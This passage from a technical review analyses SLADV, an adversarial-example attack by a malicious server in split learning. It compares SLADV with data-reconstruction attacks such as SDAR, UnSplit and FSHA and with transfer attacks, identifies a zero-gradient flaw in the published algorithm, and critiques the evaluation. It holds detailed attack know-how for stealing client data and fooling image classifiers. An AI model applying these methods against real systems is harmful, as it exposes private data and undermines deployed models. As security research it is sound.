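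When the client holds the output layer as well as the same 15 input layers, the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 is 0.0247, hardly worse than in the vanilla setting. When F3′ receives the real o2, it also correctly classifies 98.71% of the clients' training images on CIFAR-10, 73.83% on CIFAR-100 and 37.19% on TinyImageNet.

These results qualify Fan and colleagues' argument against shadow output layers. A server with suitable labelled images can train output layers that work on the clients' activations. This gives it a complete surrogate model, F3′(F2(F1′(x))), with a gradient from the loss to the pixels. SLADV's server does not have such images. It uses CIFAR-100 images against a CIFAR-10 classifier, which SDAR cannot do because it requires every class in the server's collection to be one of the target's classes.

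Within that limit, SDAR tolerates imperfect knowledge. In the vanilla setting with 15 client layers:

- Giving the server a collection one-twentieth the size of the client's raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0212 to 0.0297.
- Removing ten of the 100 classes from the server's CIFAR-100 collection raised it from 0.0220 to 0.0329.
- Replacing the matching architecture of F1′ with a plain convolutional network raised it from 0.0212 to 0.0258 on CIFAR-10.

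The U-shaped version is harder to get working. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of λ and of the label-flipping rate for each dataset and network and kept the best. They restarted training in the few trials where it failed to converge. They argue that a real server could do the same by rerunning the attack on the activations it has recorded. This is plausible because the server can tell that the imitation has worked when the decoder produces recognisable photographs, whereas SLADV's server has no comparable check.

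The decoder could also supply the pairs that SLADV's server lacks. The server could pair each reconstructed picture with the real o1 of the original and train new shadow layers on these approximate pairs. But the pictures may be too rough. An error of 0.0247 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.16, about five times the common perturbation budget of 8/255, and the lost detail may be what an adversarial perturbation exploits. Zhu and colleagues do not try this or test any adversarial examples. They measure only how well SDAR recovers images and labels.

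#### What PCAT adds, and where it fails

Like SDAR, PCAT needs labelled images, but it has no discriminator. According to Zhu and colleagues, it improves on the basic design in two ways. In vanilla split learning, where the server sees the labels, the server picks images of its own with the same labels as the client's batch. It also waits for a number of rounds before training the pseudo-client, because the client's layers change erratically at first.

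The abstract of *PCAT* presents the attack as a remedy for earlier ones that need the client's architecture and deteriorate once the client holds two or more layers. Zhu and colleagues found that PCAT also deteriorates, though only when the client holds more layers than that. In the U-shaped setting on CIFAR-10, PCAT inferred 88.66% of the labels when the client held nine input layers, with large differences between runs, but only 15.45% when the client held 15, where guessing would give 10%. Zhu and colleagues used their own implementation of PCAT because Gao and Zhang's code was not public at the time.

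*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which proposes another reconstruction attack, argues that PCAT relies too heavily on having some of the private data. Zhu and colleagues also note that PCAT allows the server's data to overlap with the client's, which they rule out for SDAR. In their slides, Gao and Zhang compare PCAT with earlier attacks on three goals: stealing the model's function, reconstructing inputs and inferring labels. These goals do not include fooling the finished model, although a pseudo-client that works with F2 would be a natural surrogate for doing so.

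### Searching for the image and the weights together

In *UnSplit*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) propose an attack in which the server tries to work out the client's image and weights from the activations alone. The server must know the architecture of F1, but it needs no dataset and does not tamper with training.

For a given o1, the server starts with a blank guess x̃ for the image and random weights for F1′, then alternates between two steps:

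1. Hold the weights fixed and change x̃ to minimise MSE(F1′(x̃), o1) + λTV(x̃).
2. Hold x̃ fixed and change the weights to minimise MSE(F1′(x̃), o1).

MSE is the mean squared difference. TV, or total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth pictures over noise. Erdoğan and colleagues found that updating the image and the weights at the same time often worked badly.

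The search can succeed only if o1 still contains much of the image. Early layers do preserve a lot: Khan and Michalas cite work from 2020 which showed that the activations exchanged in split learning retain significant information about the raw data. But even a perfect fit to o1 does not settle which image and weights produced it. Suppose the first layer computes Wx + b, and write 1 for an all-white picture. Then

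−W(1 − x) + (b + W1) = Wx + b.

The photographic negative of x therefore gives exactly the same activations as x if the signs of the weights are reversed and the bias is adjusted. A convolutional layer can reproduce this everywhere except near the edges of the picture, where padding interferes. Total variation cannot distinguish the negative from the original because both are equally smooth. A negative is nearly as good as the original for recognising the picture, but it is the worst outcome for an adversarial attack because every gradient has the wrong sign.

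The experiments suggest that the search usually did not find this solution when F1 was shallow. Erdoğan and colleagues measured a clone model's accuracy on ordinary test images, which a layer trained on negatives would probably classify badly. With one client layer, the clone reached 97.45% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 98% for the original model, and 58.03% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71%. The clone's accuracy is better evidence of a faithful imitation than a low similarity loss, because the test images pass through the imitation itself, but it still does not guarantee the right gradients.

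At the deepest of the six cuts, accuracy fell to 63.3% on MNIST and 18.54% on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues then ran UnSplit against their 20-layer ResNet, with the client holding nine or more layers, and could not recognise the reconstructed pictures at any cut. The errors on CIFAR-10 were between 0.066 and 0.068, no better than a plain grey picture would give. The search was also slow, taking 4,213 seconds for one batch at the shallowest of these cuts, whereas a training round with SDAR took 0.164 seconds. SLADV's clients hold only two input layers, so depth might not prevent UnSplit from working there, but UnSplit also needs the clients' architecture, which SLADV's server does not know.

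Erdoğan and colleagues also infer the clients' labels perfectly when the client keeps a single output layer, by checking which label would produce the gradient that the server received. They don't test whether this attack or the clone can help create adversarial examples. *Dullahan* (2024) is a server-side attack closer in purpose to SLADV, and it covers both known and unknown client architectures. However, it plants a backdoor during training and does not compute perturbations for a model without one.

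### First layers learned without the target

The attacks so far all use the target's activations. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who lacks the target's activations, weights, outputs and training data. The attack relies on an earlier finding that the first layers of a network learn much the same low-level features from a few heavily altered copies of images as from millions of different images.

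The attacker trains a small ResNet on 1,000 images from ImageNet, one for each class, with random changes such as those used in self-supervised learning. This network classifies only 2.36% of new images correctly, so the attacker discards the later layers and uses only the early ones, φ. To attack an image x, the attacker picks a guide image x_g from another class and searches for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that brings φ(x + δ) close to φ(x_g).

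Sun and colleagues add a step to allow for errors in φ. Let w be the attacker's first-layer weights, and suppose the target's are w + wA for some unknown matrix A. Since

(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax),

an error in the weights has the same effect as a change to the image. The attacker cannot find A, but it can look for the small changes to the two images that do most to push their features apart again, and then choose δ to work in spite of them:

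minimum over δ of maximum over Δ, Δ_g of d(φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x + δ + Δ)).

Here d measures the distance between features, and Δ and Δ_g have their own size limit. Sun and colleagues call this method Error TransFormer (ETF), which is unrelated to the transformer architecture.

The attacks all use PGD and were run against seven ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 adversarial examples under the ∞-norm. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

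| Surrogate | Accuracy (%), budget 0.1 | Accuracy (%), budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.99 | 66.99 |
| Whole network, 1,000 images | 50.31 | 58.80 |
| Early layers, 1,000 images | 26.69 | 47.58 |
| Early layers with ETF, 1,000 images | 17.37 | 42.61 |
| Whole network, 1.2 million images | 14.25 | 23.69 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that, at a budget of 0.1, the early layers with ETF come within about three points of a surrogate trained on the full dataset. At 0.05 the gap is almost 19 points. Even this smaller budget is larger than the common 8/255, so the method needs a rather visible perturbation to nearly match a surrogate trained on the full dataset.

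The attacker needs neither labels nor early layers trained on the same image collection. Training without labels lowered the targets' accuracy to 18.08% at the larger budget, almost as low as with labels, and early layers from a network trained on a different collection lowered it to 15.96%. Removing the random changes to the training images weakened the attack much more, leaving accuracy at 35.50%. Using more than the first block of the surrogate did not strengthen the attack, and using its final layer weakened it considerably.

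These early layers may not fit another network's F2, but the attack does not require them to. It uses only distances between feature maps, which do not change when the channels of both maps are reordered in the same way. The attack therefore avoids the problem that made ordinary transfer fail in Tu's experiment, but it does not use F2.

It is therefore unclear how much F2 contributes to SLADV. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, Sun and colleagues' attack on early layers without ETF cut the average accuracy of four classifiers from 93.74% to 27.30%, a drop of 66 points. SLADV's drop at its default setting was about 30 points, with a nominal budget of 0.3, but the targets and attack procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. Isolating the value of F2 would require attacking the same target twice with the same shadow layers, displacing the shadow layers' output in one attack and F2's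 output in the other.

### Knowledge and access compared

The table also includes SLADV and the active data-stealing attack FSHA. FSHA also uses a discriminator, but applies it to the client's layers, so F1 comes to resemble the server's own encoder. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this made the original task converge much more slowly than it did under SDAR. A client might notice the slowdown.

| Method | What the attacker must have | How it relates images to activations | Role while building the imitation |
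|---|---|---|---|
| SLADV | F2, o1, unlabelled images | Unpaired, by distance | Active by default; passive at α = 0 |
| Tu and colleagues | Intercepted features, the victim's architecture and labelled dataset | Unpaired, by discriminator | Passive; alters features later |
| SDAR, U-shaped | F2, o1, labelled images from the target's classes | Unpaired, by discriminator and through F2 | Passive |
| PCAT | F2, labelled images from the same domain | Unpaired, through F2; matches labels where visible | Passive |
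| Erdoğan and colleagues | o1, architecture of F1 | Estimates the missing image for each activation | Passive |
| FSHA | o1, control of the returned gradient, unlabelled images similar to the clients' | Unpaired, by discriminator | Active |
| Sun and colleagues | A few images, with or without labels | Uses no target activations | No contact with the target |

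## How a perturbation is computed without the output layers

After training ends, the server in SLADV connects the shadow layers F1′ to its copy of F2. The combined layers compute an estimate of o2 from an image, and Fan and colleagues choose the perturbation based on how much it changes the estimate's direction.

### SLADV's second stage

For an image x, the algorithm is:

1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero.
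2. Compute o2 = F2(F1′(x)) for the clean image and o2′ = F2(F1′(x + δ)) for the perturbed one.
3. Compute their cosine similarity, cos(o2, o2′) = o2 · o2′ / (‖o2‖ ‖o2′‖).
4. Take a step that lowers the similarity, and clip the result to the budget: δ ← Clip_ε{δ − β ∂cos(o2, o2′)/∂δ}.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of K steps.

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

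By the chain rule, the gradient in step 4 is J1′ᵀ J2ᵀ c, where J1′ is the Jacobian of the shadow layers and c is the gradient of the cosine with respect to o2′. The vector c replaces ∇L, which the server could compute only with F3 and the correct label. Because c depends only on o2 and o2′, the server needs neither a label nor the list of classes.

In the main experiments, the budget ε and the step size β are both 0.3. Fan and colleagues used a single step (K = 1) to limit the computation the attack needs.

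### A zero start gives a zero gradient

With these settings, the algorithm as written does nothing. Let u and u′ be the vectors o2 and o2′ scaled to length 1. The gradient of the cosine with respect to o2′ is then

c = (u − cos(o2, o2′) u′) / ‖o2′‖.

When δ is zero, the two images are identical, so u = u′ and the cosine is at its maximum of 1. A smooth function is flat at its maximum, so c is zero. Backpropagation multiplies c by J2ᵀ and J1′ᵀ, which leaves it at zero, so the first step does not change δ. More steps would not help, because each one would start from the same point.

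An attacker who followed the algorithm exactly would submit the original image, and accuracy would not drop. Fan and colleagues report a drop of about 30 points, so their experiments must have differed from the description. They do not mention the zero gradient or a random start, and they say they will release the code once the paper is accepted.

The update in step 4 uses the gradient itself, but the step size suggests that the code took only its sign, as PGD and most other attacks under the ∞-norm do. Without the sign, a step size of 0.3 would use the whole budget of 0.3 at every pixel only if each entry of the gradient were 1 or −1. Moving each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 0.01 in the right direction would then change the cosine by about 30, although it can never change by more than 2.

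With the sign function, a random start would solve the problem. Suppose the server first changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes a sign step of size ε and clips the total change to the same range. If the sign step increases a pixel, the pixel ends ε above its original value if the random change raised it, and between 0 and ε above if the random change lowered it. Every pixel therefore moves in the direction indicated by the gradient, by three-quarters of ε on average.

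Rounding errors could also explain the result. They may leave tiny nonzero entries in the computed c where the exact answer is zero, and the sign function turns even a tiny nonzero number into a full step. The perturbation would then consist of rounding errors passed back through the layers and amplified to 0.3 at every pixel. In that case, the reported drop would measure how well the target tolerates a strong, largely arbitrary pattern. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help to rule this out, but the paper doesn't report one.

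### Whether moving the features raises the loss

Even if the server finds a perturbation that lowers the cosine similarity, the perturbation still has to change F3's prediction. Fan and colleagues conclude from a theoretical analysis that the similarity is negatively correlated with the loss, so lowering the similarity makes the model less confident in the correct class.

The argument treats the output layers as nearly linear and compares o2 with a vector of zeros. The loss at zero should be high, because the model then has nothing on which to base a prediction. If F3 has no bias terms, all ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier are zero, each class gets a probability of 1/10 and the loss is ln 10, about 2.30. By comparison, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. Under a linear approximation,

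L(0) ≈ L(o2) − ∇L · o2,

so if the loss at zero is higher than at o2, the inner product ∇L · o2 must be negative.

This part of the argument holds up well. In the default experiments F3 is a single linear layer, and for such a layer without bias terms one can calculate the inner product exactly:

∇L · o2 = Σ pᵢzᵢ − z_y,

where the zᵢ are the scores, the pᵢ are the predicted probabilities and z_y is the score of the correct class. The sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest one. For any image that the model classifies correctly, without a tie, the inner product is therefore negative. Bias terms could change this for some images.

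But a negative ∇L · o2 shows only that the loss rises when o2 moves towards zero. This movement shortens o2 without turning it, so the cosine stays at 1. The attack lowers the cosine only by turning o2, and the sign of ∇L · o2 does not determine whether a given turn raises or lowers the loss.

#### A worked example

Suppose o2 contains three numbers, and F3 uses the first two as the scores of two classes and ignores the third. For the clean image, o2 = (2, 1, 0), so the model predicts class 1.

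| o2′ | Cosine similarity to (2, 1, 0) | Probability of class 1 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.745 | 73% | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.8, 0) | 0.868 | 35% | 2 |
| (1.6, 1.8, 0) | 0.928 | 45% | 2 |
| (2.4, 0.2, 0) | 0.928 | 90% | 1 |

Moving to (2, 1, 2) lowers the cosine similarity the most but does not affect the prediction, because F3 does not use the third number. Moving to (1.2, 1.8, 0) lowers the similarity less but changes the class. An attacker who could reach both points and wanted the lowest similarity would choose (2, 1, 2) and fail to change the class.

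The last two rows show a different problem. They are equal and opposite moves from (2, 1, 0) that lower the similarity by the same amount, but one makes the model choose the wrong class while the other makes it more confident in the right one.

The same ambiguity affects small perturbations in any network. Let v be the change in o2 that δ causes, approximately J2J1′δ, and let v⊥ be the part of v at right angles to o2. Then

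cos(o2, o2′) ≈ 1 − ‖v⊥‖² / (2‖o2‖²).

Reversing δ reverses v and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. But the loss changes by approximately ∇L · v, so if δ raises the loss, −δ lowers it. The random start therefore strongly influences whether the attacker finds the useful perturbation or its opposite.

#### Why displacement may still work

An attacker who chooses at random between two opposite moves still has a slight advantage. When F3 is a single linear layer, the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex function of o2, so its average at o2 + v and o2 − v is at least its value at o2. In the example, the loss is 0.31 on the clean image and 0.80 and 0.11 in the last two rows, which average 0.45. Moving o2 in random directions therefore cannot lower the average loss, but it may raise it too little to change many predictions.

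The effect may be small because, with ten classes, at most nine directions in o2 affect the prediction. The final layer of a standard ResNet18 receives 512 numbers, so on average only 9/512, or about 1.8%, of a random displacement's squared length would lie in those directions.

The cosine formula treats all directions at right angles to o2 alike, so SLADV favours those in which a small change of pixels produces a large change of o2, rather than displacing o2 at random. F2 was trained to produce features that F3 could use to distinguish the classes. This encouraged o2 to be more sensitive to differences between classes than to other differences, so the directions in which o2 is easiest to move may be ones that affect the prediction.

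The weights of F3 may also help the attacker. Suppose the weights that produce the correct class's score form a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as o2. That score is then nearly proportional to the length of o2′ times the cosine similarity between o2′ and o2, so turning o2 in any direction lowers the score if the length does not grow. In the worked example, the weight vector for class 1 is (1, 0, 0), which is 27 degrees away from (2, 1, 0), so some turns can raise the score.

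An experimenter who holds the whole model could test this directly by computing one set of perturbations from the cosine and another from the real loss through F3, using the same F1′ and F2 for both. The difference in their effects on the target would show how much lacking F3 weakens the attack. Fan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The server could also use the gradients ∇L that it logged during training to displace o2 only along the directions that affect the prediction. In the example, this would rule out the useless move to (2, 1, 2), because the third entry of every logged gradient is zero. The server would still not know which way to push o2 along the remaining directions.

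### Copying another image's features

Attacks on features are older than split learning, and the early ones gave the attacker a destination for the features. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that a slight change to one image could make its internal representation mimic that of an entirely different image. The attacker in this case knows the whole network. Let f_l(x) be the output of layer l, and let x_g be a guide image from another class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the objective as

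minimum over δ of ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x_g)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

To see how closely the altered representations imitated the guide image's, Sabour and colleagues used a known technique to turn the altered ones back into pictures. According to the review, these pictures resembled the guide image, although the perturbed image still looked like the original.

This objective does not need the later layers. Unlike displacement, it guarantees that F3 will give the perturbed image and the guide the same prediction if both produce exactly the same o2, whatever F3's weights are. The gradient at δ = 0 is also not generally zero, because the two images start with different features.

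An approximate match may be enough. Suppose F3 is linear, and the guide's winning score exceeds the score of class i by m. The winning class still beats class i if the distance between the perturbed input's features and the guide's is less than m / ‖w − wᵢ‖, where w and wᵢ are the weight vectors of the two classes. In the worked example, a guide with features (1, 2, 0) has a margin of 1, and the two weight vectors are √2 apart, so coming within 0.71 of the guide is enough. The starting distance is 1.41, so the attacker needs to close only about half the gap.

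A SLADV server could use the same method with F2(F1′(x)) as the feature extractor. It does not know the target's classes, but it could choose a guide that looks very different from the image it wants to alter. If it drew guides at random from ten equally common classes, nine out of ten would belong to a different class from the image. Even a photograph of a house number would work in principle, since a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns any image to one of its ten classes. The guarantee would weaken if F1′ were a poor imitation, because the real features might not match even when the estimated ones did. The budget might also be too small to bring the image's features close enough to the guide's. Fan and colleagues do not test a guide image.

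*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to attackers who hold no part of the target model. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, moving the source image's features at a chosen layer towards those of a guide image from the target class. The surrogate's features have to correspond well enough to the target model's for the perturbation to produce that particular wrong class. Sun and colleagues' attack on early layers uses the same kind of guide image.

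### Using a first perturbation as the guide

The guide can also be a direction. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019, begins with a perturbation δ₀ from an ordinary attack on a surrogate. Let v₀ = f_l(x + δ₀) − f_l(x) be the movement that δ₀ causes at layer l. In its simplest form, ILA then looks for

maximum over δ of v₀ · (f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)), subject to the same budget.

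This attack therefore pushes the features further in a direction that helped the first attack. The correct label affects it only through δ₀, but that is enough to determine which of two opposite directions to take. At δ = 0, the gradient is the layer's transposed Jacobian times v₀, so the attack also avoids starting with a zero gradient.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) compares ILA with other attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker has no part of the target model but can train a complete surrogate, a ResNet18, on labelled CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary attack, I-FGSM, takes 20 sign-gradient steps on the loss. ILA replaces the last ten with steps on the features. TAP is designed to maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed features, and it also smooths the perturbation. All three attacks can change each pixel by at most 0.05.

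The table gives the average accuracy of five separately trained targets after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The undertrained surrogate is a snapshot from partway through training.

| Attack | Accuracy (%), fully trained surrogate | Accuracy (%), undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| TAP | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| ILA, starting from I-FGSM | 11.6 | 3.3 |

On the fully trained surrogate, switching from the loss to the features halfway through more than halves the targets' remaining accuracy. TAP does about as well as I-FGSM, so pushing features away from their original values can be a strong attack at a sixth of SLADV's nominal budget. On the undertrained surrogate, I-FGSM is much better than TAP, and adding ILA no longer helps. The loss gradient is evidently very useful when the surrogate's gradients transfer well. These results are only a rough guide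 to what SLADV loses without F3, because the attacks also differ in other ways.

Miller and Vosoughi picked the best snapshot by testing them all. But for every attack except TAP, the same snapshot worked best against all five targets, so an attacker could choose one by testing on their own models. A server in split learning could easily keep snapshots of F2 too. They might not help, though, because the server's final F2 is identical to the target's, whereas Miller and Vosoughi's surrogate and targets had different weights throughout.

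The server cannot use ILA unmodified because it has no complete surrogate from which to get δ₀. It could instead search its records for a client image with a similar o2 and use that image's ∇L in place of v₀. Nearby points in feature space often belong to the same class, and when they do, the gradient would be a reasonable guess at the harmful direction. No experiment has tested this on SLADV.

In ILA, the attacker must also choose a layer. Miller and Vosoughi found that the best layer depended on the surrogate's architecture. For example, it was block 4 for ResNet18 and block 0 for MobileNetV2. SLADV's server holds the target's own F2, so it has less reason to avoid late layers than an attacker with a separately trained surrogate. The server always displaces the final output of F2, although it could use the output of any layer inside F2.

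### A known encoder with an unknown head

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading a backbone, a large network that someone else trained on a general collection of images, and adding a small classification head for their own task. An attacker can download the same backbone but does not know the head. In split learning terms, this attacker has public versions of F1 and F2 and lacks only F3.

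Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, present a "backbone attack" for this situation. It maximises

1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ)),

where B is the backbone. This is SLADV's objective with B in place of F2(F1′(·)). The procedure differs in three respects. Arakelyan and colleagues begin with a random perturbation within the budget, which avoids the zero gradient. They use the sign of the gradient and take many steps. They also keep the pixels within their valid range, which Fan and colleagues' algorithm does not mention.

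The study covers 21 public backbones trained by self-supervision, that is, without human labels. Arakelyan and colleagues tuned 352 classifiers from them on four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet photographs and one of flowers. In some classifiers they trained only the new head, which had one or three layers. In others they then trained the backbone too, so the target's F1 and F2 no longer matched the public version.

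The success rate is the share of all test images that the target misclassifies after the attack. It includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway, so the rate is higher for a less accurate classifier even if the perturbation has no effect.

On this measure, they found that the backbone attack transferred well whatever the task, the depth of the head or the tuning method, and often came close to a white-box attack. It also beat most proxy attacks, which used complete surrogate classifiers. They tuned these surrogates from the same backbone, with varying knowledge of how the developer had tuned the target.

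The comparison with a black-box attack is less informative, because Arakelyan and colleagues allow that attack only ten queries to the target per image. They describe the attack, a random search called the Square attack, as strong, but they also say that query-based attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Beating it when it has only ten queries does not show that a backbone helps an attacker more than query access does.

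Another of their experiments tests the value of F3 more directly. They trained two sets of classifiers from the same backbone, with the same data and settings except for batch size, and used one set to attack the other. This attacker knows everything about the target's training and has a complete proxy, including a head for the right classes. An attacker who used only the public backbone did at least as well on average. Both attackers had the backbone, so adding a good imitation of the head improved the attack little or not at all.

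On average, the backbone attack also changed the target's output probabilities more than the white-box attack did, but it did not generally cause more errors. This is possible because the correct class can remain the most probable even after a large change, and a small change can cause an error when two classes are nearly tied.

These results make it plausible that SLADV could succeed without the output layers, but its server also lacks the original early layers and has to send every gradient through a substitute, F1′. An attacker with a public backbone can run the early layers exactly, at least when the developer has trained only the head. Attacks on networks that were tuned in full give some idea of what happens when the early layers differ. Full tuning made the proxy attacks much less effective, and knowing more about the target's training then hardly helped, although Arakelyan and colleagues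 found the backbone attack more resilient.

The server in split learning has one advantage over an attacker who holds a self-supervised backbone. The backbone has to serve many tasks, so a given head does not use much of its output, like the third number in the worked example. In split learning, F2 and F3 train together on a single task, so there should be fewer unused features on which a displacement would be wasted.

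## What was measured against U-shaped split learning

Fan and colleagues measured how far SLADV lowers the accuracy of the trained classifier. In their default experiment, ten clients train ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the network split into parts of 2, 15 and 1 layers. The server perturbs each test image in a single step, with the budget and step size both set to 0.3.

Each of the other experiments changes one part of this set-up: the server's images, the tampering strength α, the depth of the input layers or the architecture. The runs with 4,096 images and α = 1 appear in all four comparisons with identical figures. Fan and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so one unusual result in those runs would distort every comparison.

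Small differences between settings may be due to chance. A test set of 10,000 images gives a sampling error of about half a point, and training adds more variation. Even the four equivalent runs without tampering differed by up to 1.1 points in clean accuracy.

### The server's images

The table gives the accuracy drop for the CIFAR-10 classifier, depending on the source and number of the server's images.

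| Source | 128 images | 256 images | 1,024 images | 2,048 images | 4,096 images | 8,192 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.31 | 29.43 | 31.42 | 31.65 | 29.86 | 30.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.31 | 30.31 | 30.99 | 33.21 | 35.22 | 34.29 |
| TinyImageNet | 15.47 | 25.16 | 27.38 | 28.31 | 34.77 | 33.15 |
| SVHN | 14.07 | 27.86 | 29.19 | 29.60 | 27.84 | 28.28 |

With CIFAR-100 images, the drop rises from 20.31 points with 128 images to 35.22 with 4,096. A few hundred unlabelled images work nearly as well as thousands. Averaged over the four collections, the drop grows by almost 12 points from 128 to 256 images, and by only about 3 more from 256 to 8,192.

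The pictures do not have to show the target's classes either. CIFAR-100 is a mild test of this because its pictures come from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10's and look much like them. SVHN is a harder test because its photographs of house numbers have little in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Even so, 4,096 SVHN images cause a drop of 27.84 points, only two points less than the same number of CIFAR-10 images.

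Unrelated images can work partly because the server uses them only to train the two shadow layers. The next 15 layers are the target's own, trained on the clients' 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The server computes each perturbation on the image it wants to alter, so it does not use its own collection at that stage. Fan and colleagues add that early layers mostly capture low-level features, which these datasets share. They suspect that SVHN does slightly worse because the low-level features of digits differ from those of animals and plants.

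However, the results would look similar if the shadow layers learned little from any images, which is possible because the similarity loss compares activations from different pictures. Two findings suggest that the images' content matters somewhat. With 4,096 images, SVHN causes the smallest drop against all four architectures that Fan and colleagues tested. It also causes the smallest drop at α = 0, where the server's images cannot influence the target, although the four collections then differ by only about 4 points.

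Fan and colleagues rank the collections in the order CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and, far behind, SVHN. The averages over all six sizes follow this order, but the results for most individual sizes do not. SVHN beats TinyImageNet at 256, 1,024 and 2,048 images, and TinyImageNet beats CIFAR-10 by almost 5 points at 4,096. The data support the weaker conclusion that images from the target's own distribution give the server no clear advantage.

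### Comparison with two transfer attacks

Fan and colleagues used two baselines, VR (Wang and He, 2021) and SSA (Long and colleagues, 2022), which were made for an attacker who holds no part of the target. Both are designed to find perturbations that depend less on the details of one surrogate model. VR adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, while SSA averages gradients over copies of the image with randomly altered frequencies.

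Both attacks need a complete surrogate model. Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch, with labels, on the same CIFAR-10 images that SLADV's server used. The table lists the accuracy drops.

| Images | VR | SSA | SLADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.15 | 20.88 | 31.42 |
| 2,048 | 22.48 | 24.60 | 31.65 |
| 4,096 | 23.71 | 25.43 | 29.86 |

SLADV does better in every row, without labels or knowledge of the target's architecture. But its lead over SSA shrinks from 10.54 points at 1,024 images to 4.43 points at 4,096.

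The baselines are weak because a thousand images are far too few to train a whole ResNet18 well. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, where the attacker also held no part of the target model, a surrogate trained on 1,000 images was much less effective than one trained on 1.2 million. SLADV needs to train only two layers on its few images and takes the rest from a model trained on 40,000 images.

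The comparison therefore shows that F2 helps an attacker who has few images, but not that SLADV matches an ordinary transfer attack, in which the attacker trains the surrogate on a large labelled dataset. Fan and colleagues claim competitive performance with far fewer resources, but they do not report VR or SSA with a surrogate trained on the full dataset.

SLADV's lead also depends on tampering. Without it (α = 0), SLADV's drop with 4,096 CIFAR-10 images is 12.58 points, about half the drop from VR and SSA with the same images. Fan and colleagues do not state whether VR and SSA attacked a model trained under tampering or an ordinary one. If tampering makes a model easier to fool with any perturbation, attacking an ordinary model would put VR and SSA at a disadvantage.

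The budgets may differ too. Fan and colleagues ran VR and SSA with the hyperparameters suggested in the original papers but do not say whether these included the budget. Transfer attacks of this kind commonly use 16/255, which is about a fifth of 0.3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A baseline limited to 16/255 would cause a smaller drop for that reason alone.

### Deeper input layers

Fan and colleagues also moved the first cut deeper into the network, so that the clients held more of it. In one series they kept the shadow layers fixed, and in another they made them deeper as well. The table gives the accuracy drops for two of the four image collections.

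| Depth of input layers | CIFAR-10 images, fixed shadow layers | CIFAR-10 images, deeper shadow layers | CIFAR-100 images, fixed shadow layers | CIFAR-100 images, deeper shadow layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.86 | 29.86 | 35.22 | 35.22 |
| 2 | 25.74 | 26.19 | 34.98 | 35.10 |
| 3 | 21.79 | 22.90 | 32.11 | 33.76 |
| 4 | 15.89 | 18.56 | 27.47 | 30.30 |

With fixed shadow layers, the drop on CIFAR-10 falls from 29.86 to 15.89 points, and deeper shadow layers raise it only to 18.56. Across the four collections, deeper shadow layers recover between about a fifth and slightly more than a third of the lost points. The trend is the same for every collection and much larger than expected by chance, which makes it one of the more reliable findings in the evaluation.

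The unit of depth is unclear. Depth 1 has the same figures as the default experiment, in which the clients hold two input layers, so depth cannot be the number of layers. Each further unit might add one layer, for a total of five at depth 4, or two layers, for a total of eight. The server would then still hold 12 or 9 of the 18 layers. The unit cannot be one of ResNet18's four stages, because at depth 4 the clients would hold all four and the server would have nothing.

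Fan and colleagues give two explanations for the decline: deeper input layers differ more from the shadow layers, and they capture more high-level features. The second explanation fits the data poorly. High-level features are more specific to the training data, so CIFAR-10 images should become more useful relative to the others as the cut moves deeper. Instead, the drop shrinks by 47% with CIFAR-10 images and by only 22% with CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100's hundred classes may offer more variety for training deeper shadow layers, but no experiment separates variety from the other differences between the datasets.

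The server loses some of its layers as the clients gain them, so the decline does not come only from the difficulty of imitating a deeper F1. Zhu and colleagues report a similar trend in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* for attacks that steal data rather than perturb inputs. These attacks become harder as the client holds more layers and as those layers become narrower. Fan and colleagues do not vary the width of the client's layers.

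### Other architectures

SLADV also worked against three other image classifiers. Averaged over the four collections with 4,096 images each, the drop was 27.37 points for EfficientNet, 31.92 for ResNet18, 38.45 for DenseNet and 39.04 for MobileNet. The smallest single drop was 18.80 points, for EfficientNet with SVHN images, and the largest was 45.83, for MobileNet with CIFAR-100 images.

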